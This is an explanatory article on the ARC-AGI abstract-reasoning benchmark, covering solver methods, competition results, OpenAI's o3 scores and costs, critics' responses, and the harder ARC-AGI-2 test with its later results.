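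Steps 2 to 4 are a simple refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and revises it. The check needs no human help because the examples include the answers. On a sample of 100 public evaluation puzzles, adding the revisions raised the share solved from 37% to 50%. Greenblatt calculated that reaching 50% by sampling alone would have taken about 100,000 programs per puzzle.

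Greenblatt's 50% was scored on the public puzzles. Earlier solvers had done about as well on these but much worse on the private ones, and Greenblatt endorsed a reader's comment that his method might not be the best to date after all. The public puzzles are also on the internet, so they could have been in GPT-4o's training data. But in an official test, a reduced version of the method scored 43% on the semi-private set and 42% on the public one, so memorised answers probably contributed little.

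GPT-4o's weights were the same as when it answered directly, which makes the result a poor test of claim (a) but strong evidence against claim (b). Greenblatt also used it to attack Chollet's view that a language model learns nothing once training has finished. He listed three statements that can't all be true:

- A score of 50% on ARC requires at least a little learning on each puzzle.
- Choosing the best of several thousand programs does not count as learning.
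- Language models never learn from the examples in their prompt.

He gave up the third. He argued that several thousand random Python programs would have been hopeless, so GPT-4o must have got close to the right rule by reading the examples. This is a good argument against the claim that models can only retrieve whole procedures. It is weaker against Chollet's more careful position that they recombine what they know, but only in shallow ways.

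Chollet did not regard the result as a defeat. In remarks that readers quoted below Greenblatt's post, he classed it as program synthesis, with the language model supplying intuition about where to search and the interpreter checking the results, which is consistent with what he had told Patel. One commenter objected that if any model with a Python interpreter counts as a hybrid, then "hybrids are necessary" means very little. Another answered that it still rules out a model that passes by simply writing down the answer grids. The second commenter was right, but the statement rules out only a counterexample to claim (a). Greenblatt predicted that scale would solve ARC, given suitable tools and prompting.

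How this bears on claim (c) depends on what we count. If we count attempts, needing thousands to solve a child's puzzle looks grossly inefficient, and Greenblatt took this as a sign that GPT-4o learned far less well than a person. But Chollet's formula leaves out computation, and the system saw no more examples than a person does. Under the formula, any inefficiency has to come from what the system knew beforehand, including Greenblatt's handwritten examples and everything relevant in GPT-4o's pretraining.

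### Test-time training

The other successful method, test-time training, changes the model's weights during the test, though they normally stay fixed after release. The system briefly trains the model on the examples in each puzzle, uses the adjusted model to answer, and then discards the adjustment. Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, of the team MindsAI, began using the method on ARC in 2023. Chollet told Patel that without this step Cole's system would score only 1% or 2%.

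MindsAI kept its 2024 version secret, but Akyürek, Damani and colleagues published theirs in detail in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024). They started from Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion weights, and trained it on artificial ARC-like puzzles to adapt it to the format. The system then goes through four stages for each test puzzle.

The system first turns the examples into practice puzzles. From three example pairs it can make three puzzles, each using one pair as the test and the other two as examples. It then makes more, up to a total of 250, by flipping and rotating the grids, swapping colours and reordering the examples. A changed puzzle still has a consistent rule as long as all its grids change in the same way. Next, the system trains a small set of additional weights on these puzzles, leaving the original weights unchanged. Finally,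 it attempts several flipped and rotated versions of the real test grid, reverses those changes in its answers, and submits the two most common answers.

On the 400 public evaluation puzzles, this raised the model's score from 18.3% to 47.1%. The score was 53.0% with a model another team had prepared for ARC. Adding that team's program-writing system raised it to about 62%, slightly above the average for online workers. The combined system scored only 47.5% on the semi-private puzzles.

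The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Leaving out the flips, rotations and recolourings reduced the number of puzzles solved by more than half. Training one shared set of additional weights for all the puzzles reduced it by about a quarter, which suggests that much of the benefit came from adapting to each rule separately. Larger models did better before test-time training, but afterwards a model with 1 billion weights did as well as one with 3 billion. That comparison covers a narrow range of small models, but it fits claim (a), since adaptation to the puzzle made up for a threefold difference in size.

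Chollet and colleagues wrote that no system that predicted the answer grid directly with frozen weights had scored above 11%, and that this showed classical deep learning could not generalise to new tasks. The figure presumably refers to competition entries, because their table lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 14% on the semi-private set.

Test-time training has the same implication for claim (b) as Greenblatt's method, since a language model solves the tasks. Chollet welcomed it as a way to give such models the ability to adapt, which they had lacked, and he saw it as an unusual kind of program synthesis. A typical program search combines 100 to 200 simple operations into long, intricate programs, whereas a language model contains millions of ready-made pieces, and brief training combines them in simple ways. He expected the best solvers to fall somewhere between these two approaches.

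The method does less to answer claim (c). Flipping a grid adds no information about the rule, so the 250 practice puzzles add little experience beyond the original three pairs. But the developers had to know that ARC rules still hold when grids are flipped or recoloured, and had to train the model on artificial puzzles beforehand. One collection that entrants used in 2024 contained 400,000 puzzles. Chollet told Patel that some training of this kind was fair, because a language model needs to learn the basics of objects and grids, but that tens of millions of puzzles were far more than it should need.

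### The 2024 competition

The first ARC Prize competition closed on 10 November 2024 with 17,789 entries from 1,430 teams. Each entry had 12 hours on a single, rather old graphics processor to solve the 100 private puzzles, about seven minutes per puzzle. MindsAI raised its score from 33% to 55.5%, the highest in the competition, but gave up its claim to a prize by not publishing. First place went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5% using test-time training on a model with 8 billion weights. Their system also chose between possible answers by checking which stayed the same when it transformed the puzzle.

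A separate leaderboard admitted commercial models and allowed about a thousand times as much computation, up to $10,000 per entry. Jeremy Berman led it with an evolutionary variant of Greenblatt's method, which uses the better programs as starting points for the next generation. His system scored 53.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost four times the model's score on its own. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, Berman asks whether leading models might already have the intelligence to solve ARC with enough prodding.

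| System | How it used the examples | Score | Puzzle set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | Direct answer | 0% | Public evaluation |
| 2020 winner | Brute-force program search | about 20% | Private |
| MindsAI, 2023 | Test-time training | 33% | Private |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Direct answer | 5% | Semi-private |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | Direct answer | 14% | Semi-private |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | GPT-4o writes programs | 43% | Semi-private |
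| Akyürek and colleagues, 2024 | Test-time training and written programs | 47.5% | Semi-private |
| ARChitects, 2024 | Test-time training | 53.5% | Private |
| Berman, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes programs | 53.6% | Semi-private |
| MindsAI, 2024 | Test-time training | 55.5% | Private |

The top scores on the two leaderboards were almost equal, and Chollet and colleagues inferred that good ideas mattered more than massive computation. The comparison is suggestive, but it can't isolate the effect of computation because the leaders used different methods, models and puzzles.

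Writing programs and predicting grids directly solved rather different sets of puzzles. Entries that used only one approach scored about 40% at best, and the top entries combined both. Akyürek and colleagues found that test-time training narrowed the difference. Another team's grid-predicting model had solved 42.2% of the puzzles that the team's program-writing system could solve, and test-time training raised this to 73.5%.

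One 2024 entry reached 40%, close to Greenblatt's score, using only brute-force search and no language model. Chollet and colleagues report that the 2025 winners built on the ARChitects' winning 2024 system and scored 24% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

By then the organisers had also seen that more computation raised scores. Greenblatt's score rose by about three percentage points each time he doubled the number of programs. ARC Prize noted that OpenAI had published a similar curve for o1 on mathematics problems, and said that any search with a reliable way to check its answers would improve like this. Chollet and colleagues concluded that a score means little unless readers know how much computation was used to get it. They estimated that a method like Greenblatt's could reach the 85% target with about 100 million programs per puzzle, which would cost several million dollars for 100 puzzles.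 Within weeks o3 had passed 85% with far fewer attempts.

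## What did OpenAI's o3 achieve in December 2024?

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o3 in the last of twelve daily announcements. ARC Prize had tested the model beforehand and presented the results at the event alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles, and 87.5% with far more computation. Six months earlier, Chollet had doubted that a language model would reach 80% within a year.

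The result did not win the prize, because o3 ran only on OpenAI's computers and the company had not published it.

### The two runs

At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran o3 on both the semi-private and public evaluation puzzles, first with 6 attempts at each puzzle and then with 1,024.

| Puzzles | Attempts at each | Score | Total tokens | Estimated cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 |
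| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $22 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $1,900 |

(ARC Prize still lists $167 for the third row, which reflects an older price. The $22 applies the same price as the other rows.)

On the semi-private puzzles, an average attempt took about 56,000 tokens in both runs. The longer run used more tokens because it made 170 times as many attempts. This roughly halved the share of puzzles the model got wrong, from 24.3% to 12.5%. In the longer run, the model wrote about 57 million tokens per puzzle, or some 43 million words, about the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

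o3's score is usually compared with GPT-4o's 5%, but other OpenAI models had scored in between. Knoop's list of earlier scores, which Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI reproduces in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), includes 32% for o1 at its high setting and about 50% for o1 pro, a costlier version. ARC Prize also reported that a large combination of competition entries, all running on modest hardware, could score 81% on the private puzzles. So o3 was well ahead of any other single system, but the test was already close to being beaten.

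The costs are estimates, because o3 had no price when ARC Prize tested it. ARC Prize has revised them twice by applying a different model's price to the same computation. It first used o1's price, which put the shorter run at about $20 a puzzle. In March 2025 it switched to the price of o1 pro. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think*, reports that the estimate for the longer run rose from about $3,000 a puzzle to about $30,000. At o1 pro's price, even the shorter run, which had taken first place on the leaderboard for commercial models, would have exceeded the leaderboard's $10,000 spending limit. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, which gave the figures in the table. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle.

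### What OpenAI disclosed about training

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the tested model on 300 puzzles, or 75% of the public training set, and gave no further details. OpenAI staff added that these puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data, and that nobody had done extra tuning for ARC on the finished model. They left it unclear whether o3 had only read the puzzles and their answers or had practised solving them through reinforcement learning.

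The rules allowed training on these puzzles, and Chollet had published them partly for that purpose. But ARC Prize did not test a version of o3 without this training, so nobody knows how much of the score came from it.

### How did o3 work?

Chollet offered an explanation in ARC Prize's announcement. He had long described a language model as a store of small procedures that it could retrieve but not recombine. He now wrote that o3 could recombine them while answering, by composing a chain of thought that served as a new program for the puzzle. He supposed that o3 explored many possible chains, abandoned poor ones, and used a second, learned model to judge which were promising. He compared this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which searches the lines of play that its neural network rates most highly.

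This was close to the guided search Chollet had recommended, but he saw two differences. First, the steps are in ordinary language, so a computer can't run them on the examples as Greenblatt's system ran its Python programs. Another model has to judge them, and it may judge badly when a problem is unfamiliar. This limitation is only partial, since a language model can apply a written rule to an example input and compare the result with the given output. Second, Chollet believed that o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had labelled, whereas AlphaZero had learned by playing against itself.

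Chollet said that outsiders could only speculate about the details, but by the end of the post he was describing the search as fact.

Lambert thought the numbers could be explained without the search. Dividing the apparent cost of a puzzle by o1's price per token gives about 80 million tokens, far more than a model could write in one go, and he thought this was why people had assumed some elaborate search. But spread over 1,024 attempts, that is about 78,000 tokens each, which a single model can write in one continuous chain. The token counts that ARC Prize published imply even fewer. On Lambert's account, o3 was o1 with more reinforcement learning and probably a larger underlying model, and it answered each puzzle many times, after which the most common answer was chosen.

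OpenAI's staff described o3 in much the same way. Nat McAleese wrote that o1 was "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and that o3 came from scaling up that training. In February 2025 the company published some evidence, though from programming contests rather than ARC. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* compares early versions of o3 with o1-ioi, a version of o1 adapted for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Engineers gave o1-ioi an elaborate procedure that generated 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike, and ranked the groups. It scored 213 points with a limit of 50 submissions. o3 scored 395.64 under the same limit without such a procedure, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

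The paper attributes this to strategies that emerged during o3's reinforcement learning. For instance, when an answer was hard to check, o3 often wrote a slow but simple second program, without being told to, and compared its output with that of the faster original.

Lambert's account therefore has more support. The paper describes no separate evaluator inside o3, and the strategies that emerged in training are hard to reconcile with Chollet's belief that o3 could not learn to generate and check its own reasoning without human labels. The paper doesn't rule out that people supplied some initial chains of thought. Chollet's broader idea, that o3 searches for a solution while answering, still holds if trying an approach, checking it and starting again counts as search. OpenAI has not explained how o3 chose its final answers to the ARC puzzles, so even its use of a vote is an inference.

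### The puzzles it missed

With 1,024 attempts, o3 still failed 34 of the 400 public puzzles. ARC Prize described these as straightforward for people, published o3's answers, and asked for help understanding them.

In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, Mikel Bober-Irizar, an AI researcher writing as anokas, found that grid size greatly affected o3's performance. In several cases o3 had clearly found the right idea but produced a grid of the wrong dimensions or left out a row. In a few it failed to recognise objects. Recognising them is harder for a language model than for a person because the model reads a grid one row at a time, so two vertically adjacent cells may be 60 tokens apart.

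He then sorted the puzzles by the total number of cells in their example grids. Models before o3 did well on the smallest puzzles but struggled above about 512 cells, while o3 coped with up to about 4,096. Most puzzles have around 1,000 cells. People's success rates, which he took from the study by LeGris and colleagues, hardly depended on size. o3 beat the average online worker on small puzzles but did worse on the largest.

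Larger puzzles might require more reasoning, so Bober-Irizar tried to isolate the effect of size. He took 39 puzzles that o1-mini, a small reasoning model, had solved at the first attempt, and doubled every row and column. The rules stayed nearly the same, but o1-mini solved only 8 of the enlarged puzzles. He concluded that ARC had understated the reasoning of earlier models and might overstate o3's improvement, because o3 was the first model that could handle grids of the size most ARC puzzles happen to have.

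The experiment is a good one, but Bober-Irizar had no access to o3 and could not repeat it on that model. Like Greenblatt's difficulty in getting GPT-4o to read the grids, it suggests that some of the earlier low scores came from models losing track of a few hundred digits rather than from unfamiliar rules. But a person who could reason only about small pictures would also seem limited, and Bober-Irizar asks whether the flaw is in the test or in the models.

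### The public o3 scored lower

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize tested it again. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that o3 scored 41% on the semi-private puzzles at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, where it returned no answer for 7 of the 100 puzzles. At the high setting, it answered only 37 before the testers gave up on getting a reliable score. It got 82% of those right, but they were probably the easier ones, since models at lower settings had tended to fail the puzzles it left unanswered.

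OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the one tested in December. According to ARC Prize, the public version also had less test-time compute available, accepted images as well as text, and had further training for use in chat and other products. OpenAI said it had not trained this version directly on ARC, although the model's training data from the internet probably included some of the public puzzles.

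The retest does not establish that the lack of ARC training caused the drop from 75.7% to 53%, because any of the other changes since December could also have lowered the score. It does show that the December figures did not describe the performance of the public o3. Even so, the public o3 at the medium setting was the most accurate publicly available model that ARC Prize had tested. It scored well above roughly 30%, the level at which ARC Prize said models using a single chain of thought tended to level off. On the second version of the test, neither setting reached 3%.

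ARC Prize also noticed that o3's quicker answers were more often correct, and that its wrong answers tended to be longer. Hard puzzles take more time and produce more errors, so this doesn't mean that thinking for longer made the model worse. On puzzles that the medium and high settings both solved, the high setting mostly just used more tokens.

### Those who shortened their forecasts

Chollet told readers that all their intuitions about AI capabilities would need updating. He called o3 a genuine breakthrough and advised people to plan for such systems to compete with human work on cost within a fairly short time. His reaction carried weight because he had warned about both brute computation and training for the test, and could easily have dismissed the result as a product of either. Some people had accepted his case against language models mainly because no model could do his puzzles. One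 of them had thought there was a fair chance that AGI would not arrive this century, but found that much less plausible after o3's result.

Others were more impressed by the speed of progress. Jason Wei of OpenAI pointed out that o3 had followed o1 by three months, whereas a new pretrained model had taken a year or two. Lambert expected people to be using such models extensively sooner than most of them thought.

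Chollet did not think o3 was AGI, since it still failed some very easy puzzles. He proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. In January 2025 he added that passing ARC-AGI-1 showed that a system had some fluid intelligence but gave little indication of how much.

### Marcus and Mitchell

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, objected the next day that people had seen only a demonstration, in which OpenAI had chosen to show mathematics, programming and puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests. Marcus (2024), in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*, argued that a company can generate large numbers of practice problems in advance for all of these areas, and that there was no evidence o3 was reliable in areas where this isn't possible. He thought passing ARC might be necessary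 for AGI but was certainly not sufficient.

His second post, *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, is mostly about how OpenAI presented the result. He accepted that the test had followed its own rules, but argued that an ordinary viewer of the broadcast would have thought o3 attempted the puzzles without prior practice, as a person does, when it had trained on hundreds of them. He also argued that the graphs made o3's lead over the field look larger by leaving out other strong results, including the work by Akyürek and colleagues on test-time training. According to Marcus, Chollet publicly agreed that the best experiment would have been to test the model without the ARC training.

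These complaints are fair, and the one about the missing experiment is the most serious. His other arguments are more mixed. He thought OpenAI's choice not to name the model GPT-5 strongly hinted at o3's limits, but a model's name is weak evidence. He also doubted the economics of a system that cost about a thousand times as much as paying online workers, but that objection held only if prices stayed high.

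Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who has built her own variant of ARC, called o3's performance "quite amazing" in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*. The test had attracted her because a solver should need little training, few examples and, ideally, little computation. She thought the best systems of 2024 had each violated at least one of these conditions. She first called o3's method brute force, but withdrew the term because a trained model selects which chains of thought to generate. Chollet's formula ignores computation, so her objection about computation concerns only the spirit of the test.

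Mitchell mainly asked whether o3 had solved the puzzles using the abstractions their designer intended. She recalled a neural network that DeepMind had trained on the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. The network scored very highly, but its performance collapsed when other researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. It had learned which actions suited which patterns of pixels, without any concept of a paddle. A high score on ARC could hide a similar weakness, so Mitchell proposed testing o3 on variations of each puzzle and on the same concepts in other settings. *Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities* later examined the question by checking the rules o3 stated as well as its answers.

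### Pfister and Jud

Pfister and Jud (2025) of Lab42, a Swiss institute that had hosted earlier ARC competitions, made the fullest argument that o3 was not a step to AGI. Their paper, *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, accepts Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence but defines intelligence more broadly. Under their definition, an agent is more intelligent the more efficiently it can achieve diverse goals in diverse worlds with little knowledge.

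Pfister and Jud argue that ARC puzzles, though varied, are all one kind of problem. Each rule combines operations from a small, fixed set, like the libraries that brute-force programs search. The solver never has to work out how to frame the problem, which is often the harder part in ordinary life. Because the examples include their solutions, a solver can also test any number of candidate rules before submitting an answer. They call this "massive trialling". It does not work for a robot using an unfamiliar coffee machine or a car in traffic, because mistakes there have consequences. Simulation helps only if we already understand the situation well enough to predict the outcome.

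This is a strong criticism of the test. If a system could pass ARC by a method that would fail at most practical tasks, a pass by any system is weak evidence of general intelligence. The criticism is less convincing as an account of o3. Pfister and Jud say that o3 did use massive trialling, but their evidence is Chollet's conjecture that it searched an enormous number of paths. o3 also scored 75.7% with only six attempts at each puzzle. Each attempt may have considered many candidate rules, but 56,000 tokens are too few to consider the millions of combinations a brute-force program can check.

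Their proposed replacement would place a system in a series of simulated worlds it knew nothing about, never using the same world twice. In one, it might control a robot on Mars and have to build a shelter for astronauts. In another, it might have an alien body on a gas planet in a universe with four dimensions. They reject Chollet's human standard because built-in human notions such as Core Knowledge would not help in these worlds and could be a handicap. Because the test is so general, people might do badly too, which would make the scores hard to interpret.

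### The price of the same score

A year after the preview, o3's best score had become far cheaper to match. In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 a puzzle. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* puts the cost of reaching 88% a year earlier at roughly $4,500 a puzzle, nearly 400 times as much. That factor would be about 300 with ARC Prize's first estimate of o3's cost and almost 3,000 with its second. By any of these estimates, the cost fell from hundreds or thousands of times what ARC Prize paid people to a little over twice as much.

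In August 2026, Qwen3.8-27B, a small model with 27 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 87.5%, matching o3's longer run. By November, ARC Prize listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 98.5%.

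## How was the second version, ARC-AGI-2, solved?

Chollet's team had been working on a replacement for the first test since late 2021 and released it on 24 March 2025. The new puzzles have the same format as the old ones, but the reasoning models that had done well on the original at first scored only about 3%. By June 2026 the best model scored close to 90%, and that December ARC Prize announced that four competition entries, running offline on modest hardware, had passed 85%.

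### What the designers changed

Many of the original puzzles were too simple. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of ARC methods (2026), estimates that most of them take one or two reasoning steps, so a program that tries every short chain of operations has a fair chance of solving them. Longer chains are too numerous to check, since 100 operations can form a trillion chains of six. The designers therefore wrote rules with more steps and more parts, and Chollet and colleagues describe several ways they did this.

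Some puzzles combine rules. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes outside it, and fit each into the hole of the same shape. Others require the solver to work in order, because each object's position depends on where the previous one ended up. In others, the rule varies with context. For example, the solver may have to stack shapes at one side of the grid, and the colour of their outlines determines which side.

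The remaining kind gives symbols a meaning that holds only within the puzzle. In one grid, coloured rectangles with different numbers of holes serve as a key, so a shape with two holes takes the colour of the rectangle with two holes. Chollet and colleagues say this was especially hard for current models.

The new grids are also generally larger and contain more objects. Reviewers compared all the puzzles and removed overlaps where they thought one program could solve two of them.

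The paper describes these puzzles as containing more information than the old ones, but this does not show that they have greater generalisation difficulty. Under Chollet's 2019 formula, a long rule made entirely of familiar parts could have lower generalisation difficulty than a short, unfamiliar one. The designers tested the puzzles on people and machines instead of calculating their difficulty.

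ARC-AGI-2 corrected one fault of the first version, whose puzzle sets differed in difficulty. It has 120 public, 120 semi-private and 120 private evaluation puzzles, and average human accuracy on the three sets differs by no more than one percentage point.

ARC Prize also began plotting each score against cost per puzzle on its *Leaderboard*, which calls the relationship between the two a key measure of efficiency. This makes it harder to win attention with a costly run like o3's, but cost is a rough substitute for efficiency in Chollet's sense. It covers running a finished system but leaves out the data and computation used to train it, except to the extent that a company recovers those expenses through its prices.

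### How people did

The first version had no reliable human baseline for its hidden puzzles, so the team tested the second version's candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public. Participants worked individually at computers in a conference room, with at most 34 people present at a time. They earned $115–150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved.

Chollet and colleagues counted an attempt whenever somebody looked at a test grid for more than five seconds. Of 13,405 attempts, 62% succeeded, but that figure includes attempts at many candidate puzzles that were left out of the test. For the puzzles that were selected, they report a success rate of 66% across attempts at test grids, or 75% when they group the results by puzzle.

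The designers kept a candidate puzzle only if at least two people had each solved one or more of its test grids within two tries. Two testers also completed every puzzle in the three evaluation sets. The often-repeated claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 is true of the group because the designers discarded every puzzle that failed the two-person rule. Between two and ten people attempted each puzzle, and the average participant got a quarter to a third of their puzzles wrong. A model that scores 80% therefore does better than the average participant but still fails puzzles that ordinary people can solve.

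Participants' occupation, programming skill and mathematical background had no clear relationship with their results. This is decent evidence that people do not need specialised knowledge to solve the puzzles.

The puzzles take people longer than those in the first version. Successful attempts took a median of 2.2 minutes, and the paper gives an average completion time of 2.7 minutes. *ARC-AGI-3* puts the average nearer five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. The payments work out at between $10 and $15 for each test grid solved, which can be compared with the machines' costs.

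### From 3% to 96%

In May 2025 every system scored badly on ARC-AGI-2. o3 fell from 53% on the first version to 3% on the second, the ARChitects' winning program from 2024 fell from 56% to 2.5%, and the brute-force program that won in 2020 fell from 17% to 1.6%. Chollet and colleagues treat anything under 5% as noise, since 1.6% is about two puzzles. These results show that the new test was much harder, but not that it was harder for brute force in particular.

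Commercial models then improved quickly. The scores below are for the semi-private puzzles.

| Date | Model | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 (medium) | 3.0% | not given |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | not given |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | not given |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | not given |
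| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | not given |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from ARC Prize's analysis of the 2025 results, and the 2026 scores come from its table of results, which does not list costs. Sometime in the first half of 2026, the best models overtook the average participant. Differences between the top scores now mean very little. In November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 94.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.8%, each about two puzzles from GPT-6.2's score.

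Chollet and colleagues explain the models' large improvement in their report on the 2025 contest. They say that reasoning models can reliably handle a field if pretraining covered enough of the relevant knowledge and there is some way to check an answer. ARC puzzles meet the second condition by design, because a solver can try its rule on the examples. Chollet and colleagues suspect that training data resembling ARC helped with the first.

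Models also checked their work at much greater length. On one puzzle from the first version, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a setting that reasons for longer, used 138,000 and reached the same solution. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that its solution might not satisfy the puzzle's constraints, then looked at the grid again. Chollet and colleagues regard such a chain of thought as a program written in ordinary language, which the model keeps revising until it works.

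### Refinement loops around commercial models

Outside developers got further in 2025 by building software around a model to make it revise its solutions. Ryan Greenblatt's earlier system revised its programs once, while the newer ones keep revising until a rule works on every example or the budget runs out.

Jeremy Berman, who had led the 2024 leaderboard for commercial models with a system that wrote Python, switched to rules written in English. A computer can't run those directly, so a language model has to carry them out. E. Pang kept to Python but had the system build up a library of useful pieces of code, much as Chollet had recommended in 2019. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) gives their scores on ARC-AGI-2 as 29.4% for Berman, using the model Grok-4, and 26.0% for Pang.

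SOAR, developed by a French team, also trains the language model on its own past searches, so that it gets better at proposing and repairing programs. According to ARC Prize, SOAR reached up to 52% on the first version using open models.

In early December 2025 a company called Poetiq had the highest verified score, using a refinement loop built around Gemini 3 Pro. Chollet and colleagues report that the loop raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and its cost per puzzle 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31. This made the model more expensive than the people in the human study. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 a puzzle.

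These systems were all specialised for this kind of puzzle. Chollet and colleagues expected model makers to eventually build general versions into their own products. Six months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 35 points higher than Poetiq's system. The gain fits their forecast, but it could equally have come from better pretraining or more reinforcement learning, and we can't determine the cause from the scores.

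### Synthetic puzzles and test-time training

The 2025 competition, like the earlier ones, required entries to run without internet access. Each entry had four graphics processors and 12 hours to solve 240 hidden puzzles. These limits ruled out any commercial model. The contest drew 1,455 teams, and the target score was again 85%. The winner scored 24.03% on the private puzzles, at $0.20 per puzzle.

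The winning team, NVARC, was Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, researchers at the chip company NVIDIA. They started from the 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3, an open language model. Real ARC puzzles are scarce, so they had many artificial ones generated and trained the model on them to write answer grids. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, count 3.26 million training samples, including altered copies of the same puzzles.

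During the contest, the system followed the ARChitects' 2024 design. It used test-time training on each puzzle, then built possible answers one piece at a time, abandoning any partial grid to which the model assigned too low a probability. Finally, it chose the answers that held up best when it rotated or recoloured the grids.

The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, having changed their approach. An ordinary language model writes a grid from the top left to the bottom right and can't go back to correct a cell. The ARChitects used a diffusion model, which starts with every cell of the answer hidden and fills the cells in. They then fed its guesses back into it so that it could improve them. They also had the model represent a cell's position by row and column instead of by its place in a line of text.

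More synthetic puzzles do not always help. Nguyen and Trinh, who entered the 2026 contest, wrote a program that generated 95,993 new puzzles from 12,000 rules. It accepted a rule only if it behaved differently from all the others on a fixed set of test grids, and rejected any puzzle that any of a dozen simple tricks could solve. Yet further training on these puzzles gave NVARC's model no improvement over training on 1,920 real ones, which raised its average score from 28.96% to 31.72%. (These are semi-private scores, which tend to be a few points above NVARC's private one.) Puzzles that people made with the test in mind were apparently more useful than puzzles generated from clearly distinct rules. The generated grids were typically twice as large as the real ones, and the answer had the same dimensions as the input in 10% of cases, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set.

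### Small networks that learn only from ARC

Another group of solvers does without a language model. Their networks have never read any text, and start with random weights.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper on the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) won the 2025 prize for best paper. TRM has 7 million weights, less than a five-hundredth of NVARC's. The network keeps a current answer and a separate set of working notes, both stored as numbers. It updates the notes several times, using the puzzle, the current answer and the existing notes, and then uses the notes to revise the answer. It can repeat this process up to 16 times. Reusing the same small network at every step allows a long computation with few weights. TRM scored about 45% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 8% on the second. Its score on the second version was higher than o3's at the time, though o3 was tested on a different set of puzzles.

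TRM simplified an earlier design, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), whose performance ARC Prize's *Blog* analysed in August 2025. In their report on the year, Chollet and colleagues classify both models as refinement loops. This would put them in the same category as Poetiq's system, although TRM and HRM revise numbers inside a network while Poetiq's system revises written rules.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, learns from even less data. It trains a new network of 76,000 weights on each puzzle alone. Training searches for the shortest description, in bits, from which the network can reproduce the puzzle's grids. A description that captures the rule is shorter than one that lists every cell, so the search tends to find the rule, which also gives the missing answer. Searching through all short programs would take far too long, so CompressARC uses a measure of length that changes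 smoothly with the weights and that ordinary neural-network training can reduce. Each puzzle takes about 20 minutes on a gaming graphics card. The method solved 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

Mithil Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* showed that an unusual design is not necessary. His network is a small transformer, the standard type behind language models. It trains from scratch on the public training puzzles and the examples from the evaluation puzzles, whose answers stay hidden. Each puzzle has its own learned label, a list of numbers added to the input, which lets the network learn what different puzzles have in common while keeping their rules separate. Training took an hour and a half, and the whole run cost 67 cents. The network matched TRM and HRM on ARC-AGI-1 and scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. In *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, Vakde calculated that an earlier $2 model of his cost 333 times less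 than TRM, which would put TRM's cost at around $670.

The grids are pictures, so a network designed for images might have an advantage. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2026) drew each grid on a larger canvas and trained an image network to turn the input picture into the output. It too learned only from ARC data, and with test-time training it solved 60.4% of the first version.

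All these networks did far worse on the second version. o3 lost an even larger share of its score despite having a great deal of general knowledge, so the networks' lack of such knowledge doesn't seem to explain their drop.

### Search without a neural network

AlexNot, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, has no neural network. Case and Danger built it to find out how far a solver could get without deep learning. It looks for the program that most compactly describes a puzzle's examples. An evolutionary search alters and recombines candidate programs, and hand-written pattern detectors based on Core Knowledge suggest where to look. People can read the resulting programs.

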